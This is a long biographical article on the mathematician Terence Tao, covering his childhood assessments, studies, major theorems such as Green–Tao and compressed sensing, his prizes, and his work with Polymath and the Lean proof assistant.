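# Terence Tao: his life, his mathematics and his engagement with artificial intelligence

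## Childhood, studies and early career, 1975 to 1999

Terence Tao (born 17 July 1975 in Adelaide, South Australia) is an Australian and American mathematician and a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2006. Since 2023 he has worked with Lean, software that checks each step of a proof written as code. His views on AI attract attention partly because of his standing as a mathematician and partly because he tries AI tools on his own research. The science writer Hartnett wrote in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that by 2024 Tao had become the most prominent public voice for machine-assisted mathematics.

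His parents moved from Hong Kong to Australia in 1972. Billy Tao was a paediatrician, and Grace Tao, who had a degree in mathematics and physics, taught both subjects in secondary schools. According to a much-repeated family story, their son taught older children when he was two and explained that he had learnt from *Sesame Street*. In MacTutor's *Terence Chi-Shen Tao*, an entry in an online archive of mathematicians' lives, the pupils are five-year-olds learning to spell and add. In Hartnett's account, they are six-year-olds counting wooden blocks. This minor discrepancy is a reason to rely more on the written assessments, which begin when he was four.

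### The assessments of 1983

A clinical psychologist saw Tao three times before he was six and a half. At the last interview, Tao reached maximum or near-maximum scores on the Wechsler intelligence scale for children, and the psychologist put his mental age at fourteen. *Terence Tao* (Clements, 1984), a journal article, summarizes the psychologist's reports and is the fullest record of what Tao could do as a child. Ken Clements had spent years studying children with exceptional mathematical ability. Tao's father introduced himself after one of Clements's talks, and Clements later questioned the boy at home three times.

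The first was on 16 July 1983, the day before Tao's eighth birthday. It opened with the Operations Test of the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), a written test of 60 questions. According to the published norms, an average student in Year 12, the last year of school, would score 53. Tao scored 60. Clements had given the test to many very bright primary-school children, and none had scored above 57.

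Tao then worked through eight problems in his head in nine minutes. Two were trick questions. One asked for the third side of a right-angled triangle with a perimeter of 5 cm and two sides of 2 cm each; Tao answered 1 cm, then objected that Pythagoras' theorem rules out such a triangle. The other did not give enough information for an answer, which he also noticed. He could define a group (a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element), but when asked to define a field, he said he didn't know. He sketched the curve y = x³ − 2x² + x in about a minute, although he had not yet begun calculus at school.

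He also made mistakes. One written question asked how many times the digit 1 appears in the whole numbers from 1 to 99,999. If the numbers are written with five digits, from 00000 to 99999, a 1 appears 10,000 times in each of the five places, so the answer is 50,000. Tao wrote 12,334. Clements attributed this to arithmetic errors in a sound strategy, which seems generous because Tao's answer was only about a quarter of the correct one. On another question, Tao correctly found that a car going out at 20 km/h and back at 30 km/h averages 24 km/h, but then wondered whether it should be 25 and abandoned the right answer under questioning. Clements thought the way he asked may have pushed Tao to change it.

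Five weeks later Tao knew what a field was and could prove that the numbers of the form a + b√2 make one. He could integrate several standard functions but not 1/x, which he had "not got up to" in his reading. He had reached it by the third visit, on 17 September. That day he could find a term in a binomial expansion only by writing out Pascal's triangle, but a couple of weeks later he did a similar problem quickly by formula. These gaps are better evidence than his score of 60 out of 60, which shows only that the test was too easy. The repeated visits give some idea of how fast he learnt, mostly by himself and from books.

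The second visit included one task that was a little like research. It involved taking a number, adding up the squares of its digits, and repeating the process. Starting from 7, the sequence runs 49, 97, 130, 10 and ends at 1; starting from 2, it enters a loop of 4, 16, 37, 58, 89, 145, 42 and 20. Clements asked which numbers behave in which way, and for anything else of interest. In about twenty minutes Tao sorted the one-digit numbers and stated, correctly, that no third pattern exists. He offered no proof and showed no sign of having tried larger starting numbers, but he asked whether something similar would happen in bases other than ten. Clements admitted that he was disappointed. One short task at the age of eight is very little to go on, but both the task and the result differed from the others.

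### The SAT, Julian Stanley and the Olympiads

Tao also took the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, which is scored from 200 to 800. Fulbright Australia reports that he scored 760 at the age of eight. AMSI, the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute, also gives his age as eight and says he is one of only three children in the Johns Hopkins Study of Exceptional Talent to have reached 700. A postscript to the article by Clements gives a lower score, 720 at eight and a half, which his father reported from an unofficial sitting. The most likely explanation is that he took the test more than once. A test meant for seventeen-year-olds could measure his ability better than one for his own age, on which he would have got another full score, but it still tested school mathematics under a time limit.

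In the spring of 1985, Tao's parents took him to the United States for three weeks, and there he met Julian Stanley, who directed the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Hartnett reports that Stanley said Tao had the greatest mathematical ability he had ever seen. Stanley's job was to look for such children, so his judgment carries some weight, though he was comparing Tao with other gifted children and not with mathematicians.

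The mathematicians Charles Fefferman and Enrico Bombieri also interviewed Tao at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, on a visit that MacTutor dates to 1984, when he was nine. Fefferman asked him how a man shut in a room with a hungry lion could avoid being eaten, treating both as points, if the lion was faster, slower or equally fast. Nobody now remembers Tao's answer, but Fefferman was impressed that a nine-year-old had ideas about a problem unlike anything he would have learned in class. Of the accounts of Tao's childhood, this comes closest to a research mathematician's assessment of his originality.

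Tao then represented Australia three times at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students. He won bronze in 1986, when he was ten, silver in 1987 and gold in 1988, and he remains the youngest person to have won each of the three medals. The contest consists of six problems over two days, all much harder than anything in a school syllabus. They usually need an idea as well as technique, so the medals are evidence of an inventiveness that the ACER test could not show. Unlike a research problem, which may take months and may have no solution at all, every Olympiad problem has a known solution that a teenager can find in a few hours.

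### School and Flinders University

No single school year suited Tao, so he attended several at once. In the third term of 1983 he took Year 12 mathematics, Year 11 physics and Year 8 general studies at Blackwood High School, and returned to a Year 5 class at Bellevue Heights Primary School for spelling, reading, art, drama and sport. His mother drove him between the two schools. That November he unofficially sat the state's three-hour university entrance paper in mathematics and scored 93% in under two hours. The plan for 1984 was for him to study mathematics only at home. His other subjects at school would span Years 8 to 12, with humanities at the lowest level and physics at the highest.

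In 1984 Clements had no doubt that Tao could cope intellectually with first-year university mathematics. Tao's parents were considering a degree at nearby Flinders University from 1985, when he would be nine, and perhaps a doctorate there by seventeen. They worried about whether he would cope emotionally, and he went more slowly. He took classes at Flinders while still at school, from the age of nine according to Fulbright Australia, and stayed at Blackwood until 1988. He began full-time study in 1989. MacTutor gives his age then as fourteen, while Lin (2009), in UCLA's student newspaper, says he enrolled at thirteen. He turned fourteen that July, so either could be right. Flinders counted his earlier classes towards his degree, which is why he seemed to finish two degrees so quickly. Tao has said that he "didn't really complete two degrees in four years."

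His main teacher there was Garth Gaudry, who ran the mathematics school and met him for an hour a week. They discussed real analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, as Tao worked through Walter Rudin's *Real and Complex Analysis* and then Elias Stein's *Singular Integrals*. A singular integral is a weighted average whose weight becomes infinite at one point, and the result stays finite only because positive and negative parts cancel. Under Gaudry's supervision, Tao wrote a master's thesis on singular integrals with values in a Clifford algebra, an extension of the complex numbers. In 1990, aged fifteen, he also wrote the book *Solving Mathematical Problems*, published two years later.

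Tao also had setbacks at school and university. He had taught himself the programming language BASIC from a book and was writing programs in it at six. His first publication, in a South Australian school mathematics journal in 1983, was a BASIC program for finding perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). At university he had to take a class in another language, Fortran. In an interview that MacTutor quotes, he recalls resenting this because he already knew BASIC. He defiantly wrote the final assignment in BASIC and failed the class. At school, an English essay about "home" had stumped him. The tests he had taken didn't measure whether he would put effort into something he thought pointless, or how he would manage without clear rules. Clements had seen a hint of the problem with effort in 1983, when he noted that Tao disliked checking his work and wrote down just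 enough to convince a reader that he could do the problem.

Tao's own CV, UCLA's *Vitae and Bibliography for Terence Tao*, dates his BSc with honours to December 1991 and his MSc to August 1992. Given his birthday, he was sixteen for the first and just seventeen for the second. Other accounts give different ages. Hartnett has him graduating at fifteen, UCLA's *Terence Tao* gives sixteen for both degrees, Flinders University itself puts the master's at sixteen, and King Faisal Prize's *Professor Terence Chi Shen Tao* gives seventeen for both.

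Flinders awarded Tao its University Medal in 1992. That year, at seventeen, he also became the Australian Fulbright programme's youngest ever scholar, with funding for postgraduate study in the United States. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who had met Tao in Adelaide in 1985, supported his early admission to Princeton. Erdős predicted in his letter that Tao would develop into "a first-rate mathematician and perhaps into a really great one."

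### Princeton and harmonic analysis

Tao left for Princeton University in the autumn of 1992. It was his first time away from home, and his father stayed for the first week of classes to teach him how to do laundry and open a bank account. Mathematics had come so easily to him until then that, according to MacTutor, he had developed no study skills. He barely passed an examination in mathematics at Princeton, and afterwards resolved to work harder.

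His adviser was Elias Stein, whose book he had read with Gaudry. Tao recalls that at their weekly meetings he would report everything he had tried on his current problem, mostly without success. Stein would listen, think for a moment, and take a preprint from his filing cabinet by people who had overcome a similar difficulty. Tao could often adapt the method, and by the following week he would have run into the next obstacle. He says the meetings taught him the value of experience, because Stein could move a problem further in a few minutes than Tao could in a week. An Olympiad probably could not have taught him this, because contestants work alone and cannot consult the literature.

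Stein's subject was harmonic analysis, the study of functions by breaking them into waves of different frequencies. Sound is the usual example. The air pressure from a chord traces one complicated curve over time, and that curve is a sum of simpler waves, including those of the separate notes. For a function f that repeats every 2π, the decomposition is

f(x) = Σ cₙ e^(inx), where cₙ = (1/2π) ∫ f(x) e^(−inx) dx over one period.

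The number cₙ tells us how strong the wave of frequency n is and how far it is shifted. Since the sum is usually infinite, mathematicians ask whether it converges to f, and at which points. Much of the field consists of proving bounds on how large or rough the function can become when the waves are altered, for instance by damping the high frequencies.

Tao's doctoral thesis was titled *Three Regularity Results in Harmonic Analysis*, where regularity means how well behaved a function is. Two papers he published alone in 1996, the year he finished, show the kind of questions he was working on. One concerns Riesz means, a way of adding up waves that fades out the high frequencies gradually. A wave of frequency ξ gets the weight (1 − |ξ|²/R²)^δ up to a cut-off R and zero beyond it. The smaller δ is, the more abrupt the cut and the harder the result is to control. At the borderline value of δ,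 the usual bound on overall size can fail, and mathematicians look for a weaker "weak-type" bound, under which the size of the set of points where the output exceeds a height λ shrinks at least as fast as a fixed power of 1/λ. The other paper is about whether sums of wavelets, which are short bursts of wave localised in space, return the original function at almost every point.

Tao's doctorate is dated June 1996, when he was twenty and a few weeks from his next birthday. Infosys Prize's *Prof. Terence Tao* gives his age as twenty-one. His thesis later appeared in a World Scientific volume, according to a 2003 version of his CV, UCLA's *Vitae and Bibliography for Terence Tao*.

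### First years at UCLA

UCLA hired him in 1996 as a Hedrick Assistant Professor, a temporary post he held until 1998. The first course he taught was complex analysis. He was the sole author of three of his four papers from 1996, but three of the four dated 1998 were joint work, two with Markus Keel and one with Ana Vargas and Luis Vega.

He became a full professor at twenty-four, the youngest in UCLA's history. His current CV is inconsistent about the year. Its short biography describes him as a professor since 1999, but its table of posts lists him as acting assistant professor in 1999 and full professor from 2000. The table in the 2003 version, written much closer to the event, has the same entries, so 2000 is the better date. If the age is also right, he was promoted before 17 July 2000, when he turned twenty-five.

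## His main theorems and the prizes they won

As a full professor, Tao worked well beyond harmonic analysis, the subject of his thesis. He proved his best-known theorem, on prime numbers, with Ben Green. He, Emmanuel Candès and Justin Romberg worked out when a computer can reconstruct an image from very little data. He worked alone on a third result, about the equations of fluid flow.

### The Green–Tao theorem

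The primes 7, 37, 67, 97, 127 and 157 form an arithmetic progression, a list in which each number exceeds the one before by the same amount, here 30. The run of primes ends at six because the next number, 187, is 11 × 17. In 2004 Green and Tao proved that the primes contain infinitely many arithmetic progressions of every finite length.

People had probably suspected that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of any length since about 1770, when Lagrange and Waring studied how far apart the terms must be. In 1939 van der Corput proved that there are infinitely many progressions of three primes, but the question remained open even for four. In *The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions*, Green and Tao single out a result by Heath-Brown that came close. He proved that there are infinitely many four-term progressions in which three terms are prime and the other is either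 prime or a product of two primes. The longest progression of primes found by computer had 23 terms and started at 56,211,383,760,397.

The obvious tool was a theorem that Endre Szemerédi proved in the 1970s, but it did not apply to the primes. It guarantees progressions of every length in any set of whole numbers with positive density, meaning a set that contains at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N as N grows. The primes' share falls towards zero, roughly as 1/log N, from 25% of the numbers up to 100 to about 8% up to a million and about 5% up to a billion. A version of Szemerédi's theorem with much better numerical bounds would have covered sets as thin as the primes, but the best bounds available were far too weak.

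The primes are sparse among all whole numbers, so Green and Tao measured their density among the "almost primes", numbers with few prime factors, where they are not sparse. *The Green-Tao theorem* (2014), an exposition by David Conlon, Jacob Fox and Yufei Zhao, divides the proof into two parts. One proves a version of Szemerédi's theorem for dense subsets of a sparse but random-looking set. The other constructs such a set in which the primes are dense.

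For the construction, Green and Tao gave each number a weight ν, concentrated on the almost primes and averaging about 1. They adapted it from work by Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım on gaps between primes. The weight has to be pseudorandom, which involves two conditions. Under the "linear forms" condition, products of weights at linked places also average about 1. For example,

average of ν(x) ν(x + a) ν(x + b) ν(x + a + b) ≈ 1

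as x, a and b vary. In other words, whether one of the four numbers is almost prime is practically independent of the other three. The second condition, on correlations, limits how often several fixed shifts of the same number can all be almost prime. Proving such conditions for the primes themselves would be harder than proving the theorem. Almost primes are easier because sieve methods, which remove multiples of small primes, can count them accurately.

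One obstacle is that primes are not random with respect to small divisors. For instance, no prime leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6. Green and Tao dealt with this by looking only at numbers one more than a multiple of W, the product of all primes up to a slowly growing limit.

To transfer Szemerédi's theorem to the primes, Green and Tao then took a function f that picks out the primes, scaled so that it never exceeds ν, and split it into a random-looking part and a structured part, with a negligible error. They showed that the random-looking part contributes almost nothing to the count of progressions. The structured part is bounded, so it behaves like a dense set, and the ordinary Szemerédi theorem gives progressions in it. The random-looking part cannot cancel these, so the primes must contain progressions too.

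The argument also applies to any subset that contains a fixed share of the primes. About a quarter of all primes end in 7, including the six in the example above, so these primes contain progressions of every length. But the proof does not help find long progressions, and it guarantees only a small fraction of the number that mathematicians expect. It also leaves open a broader conjecture of Erdős, that any set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity contains progressions of every length.

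MacTutor quotes Tao as saying that the transfer step borrowed techniques from all four known proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. Green had already proved the three-term case for dense subsets of the primes. Later mathematicians simplified the argument. *A relative Szemerédi theorem* (Conlon, Fox and Zhao, 2013) showed that a much weaker form of pseudorandomness is enough.

### Compressed sensing

Candès, then at Caltech, was working with radiologists on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the waves that make up a picture, and the more measurements it takes, the longer the patient must lie still. In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) describe a test on a standard artificial image, with 512 samples along each of 22 lines through the plane of frequencies. When they set all the unmeasured frequencies to zero, the picture was badly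 distorted. They recovered the original exactly by choosing, from all the pictures that fit the data, the one with the smallest total variation, which is roughly the sum of the jumps in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

Candès recalled in *Compressed Sensing Makes Every Pixel Count*, an article in the series *What's Happening in the Mathematical Sciences*, that the radiologists thought he was fudging. His children and Tao's attended the same preschool, and he mentioned the puzzle to Tao at drop-off. Tao first looked for a counterexample. When none worked, he conceded that Candès might be right, and within a few days he had helped Candès get past the point where he was stuck. Candès contributed the observation and part of an explanation, and Tao helped turn them into a general theory.

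The theory depends on sparsity. A signal is sparse if most of its entries are zero, perhaps after a change of description: a photograph has few black pixels, but a small number of wavelets can capture nearly all of it. Suppose a signal has two entries, x and y, and the only measurement is

x + 2y = 2.

Infinitely many pairs fit. The traditional least-squares method minimises x² + y², which gives (0.4, 0.8), with no zeros. Compressed sensing minimises |x| + |y| instead. Along the line x = 2 − 2y this sum is |2 − 2y| + |y|, which is smallest at y = 1. This gives the sparse answer (0, 1), whose sum is 1, compared with 1.2 for the least-squares answer. Geometrically, least squares is like expanding a circle around the origin until it touches the line. Compressed sensing is like expanding a diamond, which tends to touch the line at a corner. The corners lie on the axes, where one entry is zero.

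The example also shows how the method can fail. The signal (2, 0) is just as sparse and gives the same measurement, but the method would still return (0, 1). With a single measurement, no method could tell the two apart. Candès and Tao needed a condition on the measurements that excludes such confusions, and in *Decoding by Linear Programming* they defined one, now called the restricted isometry property. Write the measurements as a matrix A acting on a signal s. For each whole number S, let δ_S be the smallest number for which

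(1 − δ_S)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖s‖²

holds for every signal s with at most S nonzero entries, where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries. A small δ_S means that measuring a sparse signal hardly changes its length. Two different S-sparse signals differ by a signal with at most 2S nonzero entries, so if δ_2S is below 1 the difference cannot measure as zero and the two signals cannot give the same data. In the example, the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, −1), which does measure as zero.

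Candès and Tao proved that if δ_S + δ_2S + δ_3S < 1, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries recovers every S-sparse signal exactly. A computer can do this efficiently, whereas trying every placement of the nonzero entries would take far too long. Random measurements almost always satisfy the condition, and the number needed is only a little larger than the number of nonzero entries. In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005) showed that when the data contain errors, the error in the recovered signal is at most a constant times the error in the data. The constant is about 8.8 in one typical case.

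David Donoho of Stanford, who had taught Candès, announced similar results in 2004. Seismologists had already used the idea without a proof in the late 1970s, getting better pictures of underground rock than the accepted theory allowed. In *From Blackboard to Bedside*, a briefing for the US Congress, Donoho (2017) argued that the theorems mattered because MRI researchers had seen isolated successes but did not know how far to trust them. He reported that doctors at Stanford had cut some children's scans from 8 minutes to 70 seconds by 2009, and that in 2017 US regulators approved two commercial systems that were 8 to 16 times faster for heart films and three-dimensional imaging. Donoho was arguing for federal research funding and had a stake in this account, but he also credited the engineers and doctors, among them Michael Lustig, who turned the mathematics of Tao and others into working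 scanners.

### The averaged Navier–Stokes equation

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a viscous fluid changes. In units where the viscosity is 1, and with the pressure eliminated, they become

∂u/∂t = Δu + B(u, u).

The term Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the flow. B(u, u) represents the fluid carrying itself along, which can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller eddies. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can blow up, reaching infinite values in finite time.

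The main thing mathematicians could use was energy. B moves energy around without creating any, so

½∫|u(T)|² dx + ∫₀ᵀ∫|∇u|² dx dt = ½∫|u(0)|² dx.

The energy at time T, plus the energy viscosity has removed by then, equals the energy at the start. This identity gives weaker control at small scales. Shrinking a flow to a tenth of its size and making it move ten times as fast gives another solution with only a tenth of the energy. A limit on the total energy therefore still allows violent motion in a tiny region. Experts call the problem "supercritical" for this reason, and had long doubted that the energy identity and standard estimates on B could settle it. But this was only a rule of thumb, and people kept trying.

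In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) turned the rule of thumb into a theorem. He replaced B with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The new term obeys the same energy identity and essentially the same estimates on its size, yet he constructed a smooth starting flow that blows up under the averaged equation. Any proof of smoothness that used only the energy identity and those estimates would also apply to the averaged equation, where the conclusion is false, so no such proof can be correct.

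To produce the blowup, Tao had to push energy into ever smaller scales faster than viscosity could remove it. He started from a simplified model by Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović, in which energy passes along a chain of scales. In the three-dimensional version, energy starts moving to the next scale before all of it has arrived from the previous one, so it spreads across scales and viscosity prevents the blowup. Tao gave each scale four variables instead of one and connected them like an electronic circuit. "Pump" gates move energy from one variable to another, "amplifier" gates use one variable to set off exponential growth in another, and "rotor" gates turn energy back and forth between two variables under the control of a third. Together, the gates hold the energy at one scale for a while and then abruptly release nearly all of it to the next.

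The flow in effect builds a smaller, faster copy of itself and erases the original. If each copy were half the size of the last, it would run about 5.7 times as fast, while viscosity would act only 4 times as fast. The times between copies shrink geometrically, so infinitely many copies form in a finite time.

Others had found blowup in related equations, but those equations either lacked the energy identity or had it only in five or more dimensions. Jin and Zhou (2018), in *Finite time blow up for a model of incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, later gave a much simpler model with the identity, but again only in five or more dimensions. Tao's equation is artificial, and he did not claim to have ruled out proofs that use finer features of the real B. An anonymous referee found an error in the paper's first version, and Tao fixed it by including rescaled copies in the average.

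Tao suggested that a real fluid might be made to do something similar if one could build logic gates out of moving fluid. On his blog, Tao (2014) wrote that he was increasingly inclined to believe that the true equations can blow up, though only from a very small set of starting flows. In November 2026 Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, relying heavily on AI, proved that the true equations can blow up even with no outside force on the fluid, which rules out any proof of smoothness.

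### Four other results

Tao's work with Allen Knutson, published in 1999, concerns Hermitian matrices, a type of square array of complex numbers whose characteristic values, or eigenvalues, are always real. The problem is to determine what eigenvalues the sum of two such matrices can have when the eigenvalues of each are known. For example, the largest eigenvalue of the sum cannot exceed the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices added together. In 1962 Alfred Horn conjectured a complete list of such inequalities. Alexander Klyachko reduced the conjecture to a problem about whole numbers, which Knutson and Tao solved using honeycomb-shaped diagrams.

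The Erdős discrepancy problem is about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. In the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the running total never gets beyond 1, but every second term is −1, so the running total of those terms moves ever further from 0. Erdős asked whether any sequence could keep the running totals within one fixed bound, whether you add every term, every second term, every third term and so on. In 2015 Tao proved that none can, building partly on an earlier Polymath collaboration.

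The Collatz problem concerns a rule that halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. The conjecture is that repeating this rule eventually leads to 1 from every positive starting number. In 2019 Tao proved that almost all starting numbers N eventually reach a value below f(N), for any function f that grows to infinity, however slowly, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of N. This is well short of the conjecture, because "almost all" still allows infinitely many exceptions and a small value need not lead to 1.

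The de Bruijn–Newman constant comes from the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. Mathematicians can deform the function by a process like the spreading of heat, and the constant is the point in that process from which all the zeros lie on the line. The hypothesis is equivalent to the constant being at most zero. In 2018 Brad Rodgers and Tao proved that it is at least zero. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 showed that it is also at most zero, so it is exactly zero. The hypothesis is therefore only just true, because running the heat process backwards by any amount moves some zeros off the line.

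### Prizes and shared credit

Tao received the Fields Medal in August 2006, at 31. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medal Terence Tao* cites his work in partial differential equations, combinatorics, harmonic analysis and additive number theory. The accompanying announcement listed the Green–Tao theorem first, then his work on wave equations and on the Kakeya problem, which grew out of asking how little space a needle needs to turn around. Compressed sensing was too new to have reached hospitals, and his discrepancy, Collatz and averaged Navier–Stokes results came years later, so the award did not take them into account.

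According to the announcement, Tao had also written over 80 papers, with over 30 collaborators. Mathematicians normally list authors alphabetically, as Tao and his co-authors did on all the joint papers described here, so the order of names doesn't show how much each person contributed. The medal doesn't show this either, because it went to Tao for a body of work, and Green, an equal author of its most famous theorem, did not receive one. The papers Tao wrote alone, including those on discrepancy, Collatz and the averaged equation, are better evidence of what he can do without a co-author, though these too used other people's ideas.

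Colleagues have also commented on Tao's range. Charles Fefferman, who had quizzed the nine-year-old Tao about the lion, said in 2006 that one way to get unstuck on a problem was to interest Tao in it. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, wrote that gaps in Tao's knowledge are hard to find and that any you find may be gone a year later. Both are admirers, but they are well placed to judge, and the variety of subjects in Tao's theorems supports their view.

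The MacArthur Foundation also gave him a fellowship in 2006, a grant to an individual with no conditions on its use. The Royal Society dates the fellowship to 2007, probably because the grant ran from that year. In 2012 he shared the Crafoord Prize, from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, with the analyst Jean Bourgain. The prize was for their work in seven areas, and the citation does not separate their contributions. Prizes for particular papers make it clearer whose work was recognized. The Information Theory Society gave its 2008 paper award to Candès and Tao for a paper they wrote together on compressed sensing, and to Donoho for one he wrote alone on the same subject.

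Tao questioned the concentration of rewards when he became one of the first five winners of the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics, announced in June 2014. According to Kendall, writing for UCLA, each was to receive $3 million. Tao tried to talk one of the founders, the investor Yuri Milner, out of it. In a *New York Times* interview quoted on an American Mathematical Society blog, he called the size of the award "ridiculous", said he did not feel he was the most qualified, and suggested that more prizes of smaller amounts might do more for mathematics. Scientific American's *With Awards Like the Breakthrough Prize, Who Needs a Nobel?* reports Milner's view that spreading money widely already works and that this prize was meant to raise public awareness of science. Tao accepted the money, and Mitchell (2014) reported in UCLA's student newspaper that he might use some of it for open-access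 journals or online research collaborations. He later used part of it to set up student fellowships.

In 2026 Australia appointed him a Companion of the Order of Australia, the order's highest rank, for "eminent service to the mathematical sciences", to mathematicians around the world and to university education.

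## His experiments with mass collaboration, computer-checked proof and AI tools

Most of the papers described so far have between one and three authors. From 2009 Tao also took part in attempts to do mathematics in much larger groups. Checking so many people's work was difficult, which eventually led him to proof assistants.

### The Polymath Project

Tao started his blog, *What's new*, in 2007 and posted regular updates on his research. Hartnett writes that Tao enjoyed the long exchanges in the comments and hoped they would produce new ideas. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, who also had a blog, proposed something more organized, which he called the Polymath Project. He would post a research problem, and anyone with anything to say about it could join in. Tao commented on the first post that the project needed problems that would break into simpler ones for people to work on in parallel.

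Gowers began with the Hales–Jewett theorem, about patterns that must appear when you colour the cells of a grid. Dozens of mathematicians wrote thousands of comments, and within months they had proved a more exact version of the theorem. They published it under the name D.H.J. Polymath. Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade, and Tao led some of them.

One of Tao's experiments in mass collaboration was Polymath8, a project on gaps between primes. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70 million apart, the first such proof for any fixed distance. Zhang had not tried to make the number small, and the participants lowered it to 4,680 by tightening separate parts of his proof. James Maynard then reached 600 by a different method, which Tao had also found independently. A second round of the project combined the methods and lowered the number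 to 246 in 2014. The group was very good at improving an argument, but the main new ideas came from individuals.

Somebody also had to check every contribution, and more participants meant more mistakes. In the Scientific American interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Tao said that five collaborators is usually about the maximum, because it is hard to work with strangers unless you can check their work line by line.

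He had already suggested a way around this in November 2014, on a panel of Breakthrough Prize winners. He said mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of people, with computers checking the results. They might write papers in a language that software could translate into formal proof, and "every so often you'll get a compilation error" when the computer could not follow a step. According to Hartnett, the moderator and the other winners thought this was preposterous.

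### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, a theorem and its proof are a piece of code. A very short example is

theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b

The part before ":=" states that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The part after it is the proof, which here only cites a fact that Lean's users have already proved. If you tried to prove a − b = b − a this way, Lean would report an error.

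For longer proofs, users write commands called tactics, which search the library for useful facts or simplify an expression. Lean translates the result into steps of a very simple logic, and a small program called the kernel checks them. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel applies the same checks whether the proof came from a professor, an anonymous volunteer or another program. Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, argued in the magazine Asterisk that this automatic checking removes the bottleneck that had limited Polymath.

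People still have to read the statements, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so there is much less to check. In *The Equational Theories Project*, a paper Tao co-wrote, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) stress that Lean's kernel only checks a proof against the theorem as typed. If a definition does not mean what its author intended, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The kernel could also contain a bug, though such bugs are rare.

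### Learning Lean

In 2022 Tao began organizing a workshop on the uses of computers in mathematics. He expected Lean to take months to learn, but a co-organizer, Kevin Buzzard, persuaded him to try it. On 9 October 2023 he announced on social media that he would try Lean.

He practised on a small result of his own, prompted by a question on the forum MathOverflow about Maclaurin's inequality. The inequality states that if you take the products of every choice of k numbers from a list of positive numbers, average them, and take the k-th root, the result never increases as k increases. For the list 1, 2, 3, the results for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 2, about 1.91 and about 1.82. Tao proved a variant that allows negative numbers, wrote it up in ten pages, and thought he might formalize it in a week.

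It took him four weeks, and the obvious steps caused much of the trouble. No reader would ask for a proof that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, but for Lean, Tao had to find a lemma for this in Mathlib, its library of formalized mathematics. He also had to specify each time whether "3" was a natural number, an integer or a real number, and his code kept failing because he forgot. Tao (2023) reported on 21 October that a proof of less than a page had become 200 lines of Lean. About 50 of those lines covered one step that relied on a routine calculus exercise, showing that log(eᵗ + a) is convex in t when a is positive.

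Six days later, Tao (2023) wrote that each line of another part of the proof was taking about an hour to formalize. By then he was working on a repaired version, because he had found a small error while formalizing the original. The expression ½ log((n − 1)/(n − k − 1)) in his paper is infinite when n = 3 and k = 2. He finished formalizing the paper's result, a minor one, on 6 November.

### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project

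Three days later Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of Katalin Marton's polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. It concerns sets whose elements, added in pairs, give few distinct sums. Ten numbers chosen at random usually have about 55 such sums, counting those of a number with itself. The numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19, from 2 to 20, because many pairs have the same sum. Regular patterns like this one produce few sums, and the conjecture addresses the converse, how regular a set must be if it has few sums.

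The November paper answered this for strings of 0s and 1s of a fixed length, added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. Here the perfectly regular sets are subgroups, in which adding two members always gives another member. All the strings that begin with 0, for example, form a subgroup. The paper proved that if a set A has at most K times as many sums as members, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A. "Polynomial" refers to this bound, which is a fixed power of K. Earlier bounds grew faster than any such power.

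On 13 November Tao invited volunteers to help him formalize the proof. His co-authors had little interest in learning Lean. Within a day a doctoral student, Yaël Dillies, had set up a "blueprint" in 13 sections. A blueprint sets out the proof in ordinary mathematical language as a list of small lemmas, each linked to its Lean code. Tao cut lemmas that might run to 20 lines in a normal paper down to about five, so that a volunteer could take one on without much preparation.

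For the first week the group mostly formalized basic facts about entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof relies on. On 22 November Tao posted a list of 22 lemmas for people to claim. By the end of the month he had more volunteers than work. When he suggested one extra task on 28 November, Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes. The project took three weeks. Tao said there were more than 20 participants, while Plus reports about thirty, including computer scientists and people who simply enjoyed puzzles.

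Tao was struck that people could prove a lemma without fully understanding the rest of the argument, while people who understood the argument could work on the blueprint without knowing much Lean. He had written little of the code himself, which he took as a sign that mathematicians could lead such projects without being skilled programmers.

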